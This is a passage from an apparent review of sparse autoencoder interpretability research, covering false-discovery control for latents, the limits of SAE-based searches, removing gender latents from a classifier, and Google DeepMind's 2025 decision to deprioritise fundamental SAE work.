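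Searching through thousands of latents also turns up false leads. If none of 32,768 latents were related to sentiment, about 1,600 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) corrects for this in a small experiment on Pythia-70M. It compares each of the 512 most active latents with an artificial copy that has similar correlations with the other latents but no independent link to sentiment. The procedure, designed to limit false discoveries to about 10%, kept 129 latents. The paper describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, because a latent that is irrelevant to sentiment may be a good one for something else.

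Researchers can check a composed latent more easily than they can notice a missing one. If a latent for protests in Mexico predicts interest in a headline, they can label headlines separately for protests and for Mexico and see which matters. But if the SAE has no latent for the real cause, its output will give them no reason to look for it. Searching with an SAE can therefore find problems in a model, but it can't show that there are none.

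Marks sees another use. Suppose a classifier of professions relies on gender, and every doctor in its training data is a man and every nurse a woman. No labelled examples separate the two properties, so nobody can train a probe that detects only gender. A person could instead read the latents' labels and remove the latents about gender. Marks concedes that deleting gendered words from the text worked well in the case he studied, which made the demonstration less impressive. This use also depends on the latents being simple, since removing a latent for "female nurse" would remove some of the information about profession too.

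### The position of Google DeepMind

In the same March 2025 update, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would give lower priority to fundamental research on SAEs. They were persuaded by the combination of the probing result, negative results from other groups, and known problems such as absorption and poor sensitivity. They thought it unlikely that SAEs would transform interpretability soon and suspected that the field had invested too much in them. They still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring unexplained behaviour and said they might return to the research if its core problems became easier to solve.

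They recommended that others work less on improving reconstruction at a given sparsity and more on understanding particular failures, and they cited Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. Google DeepMind continued to build SAEs, and later in 2025 it released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models.
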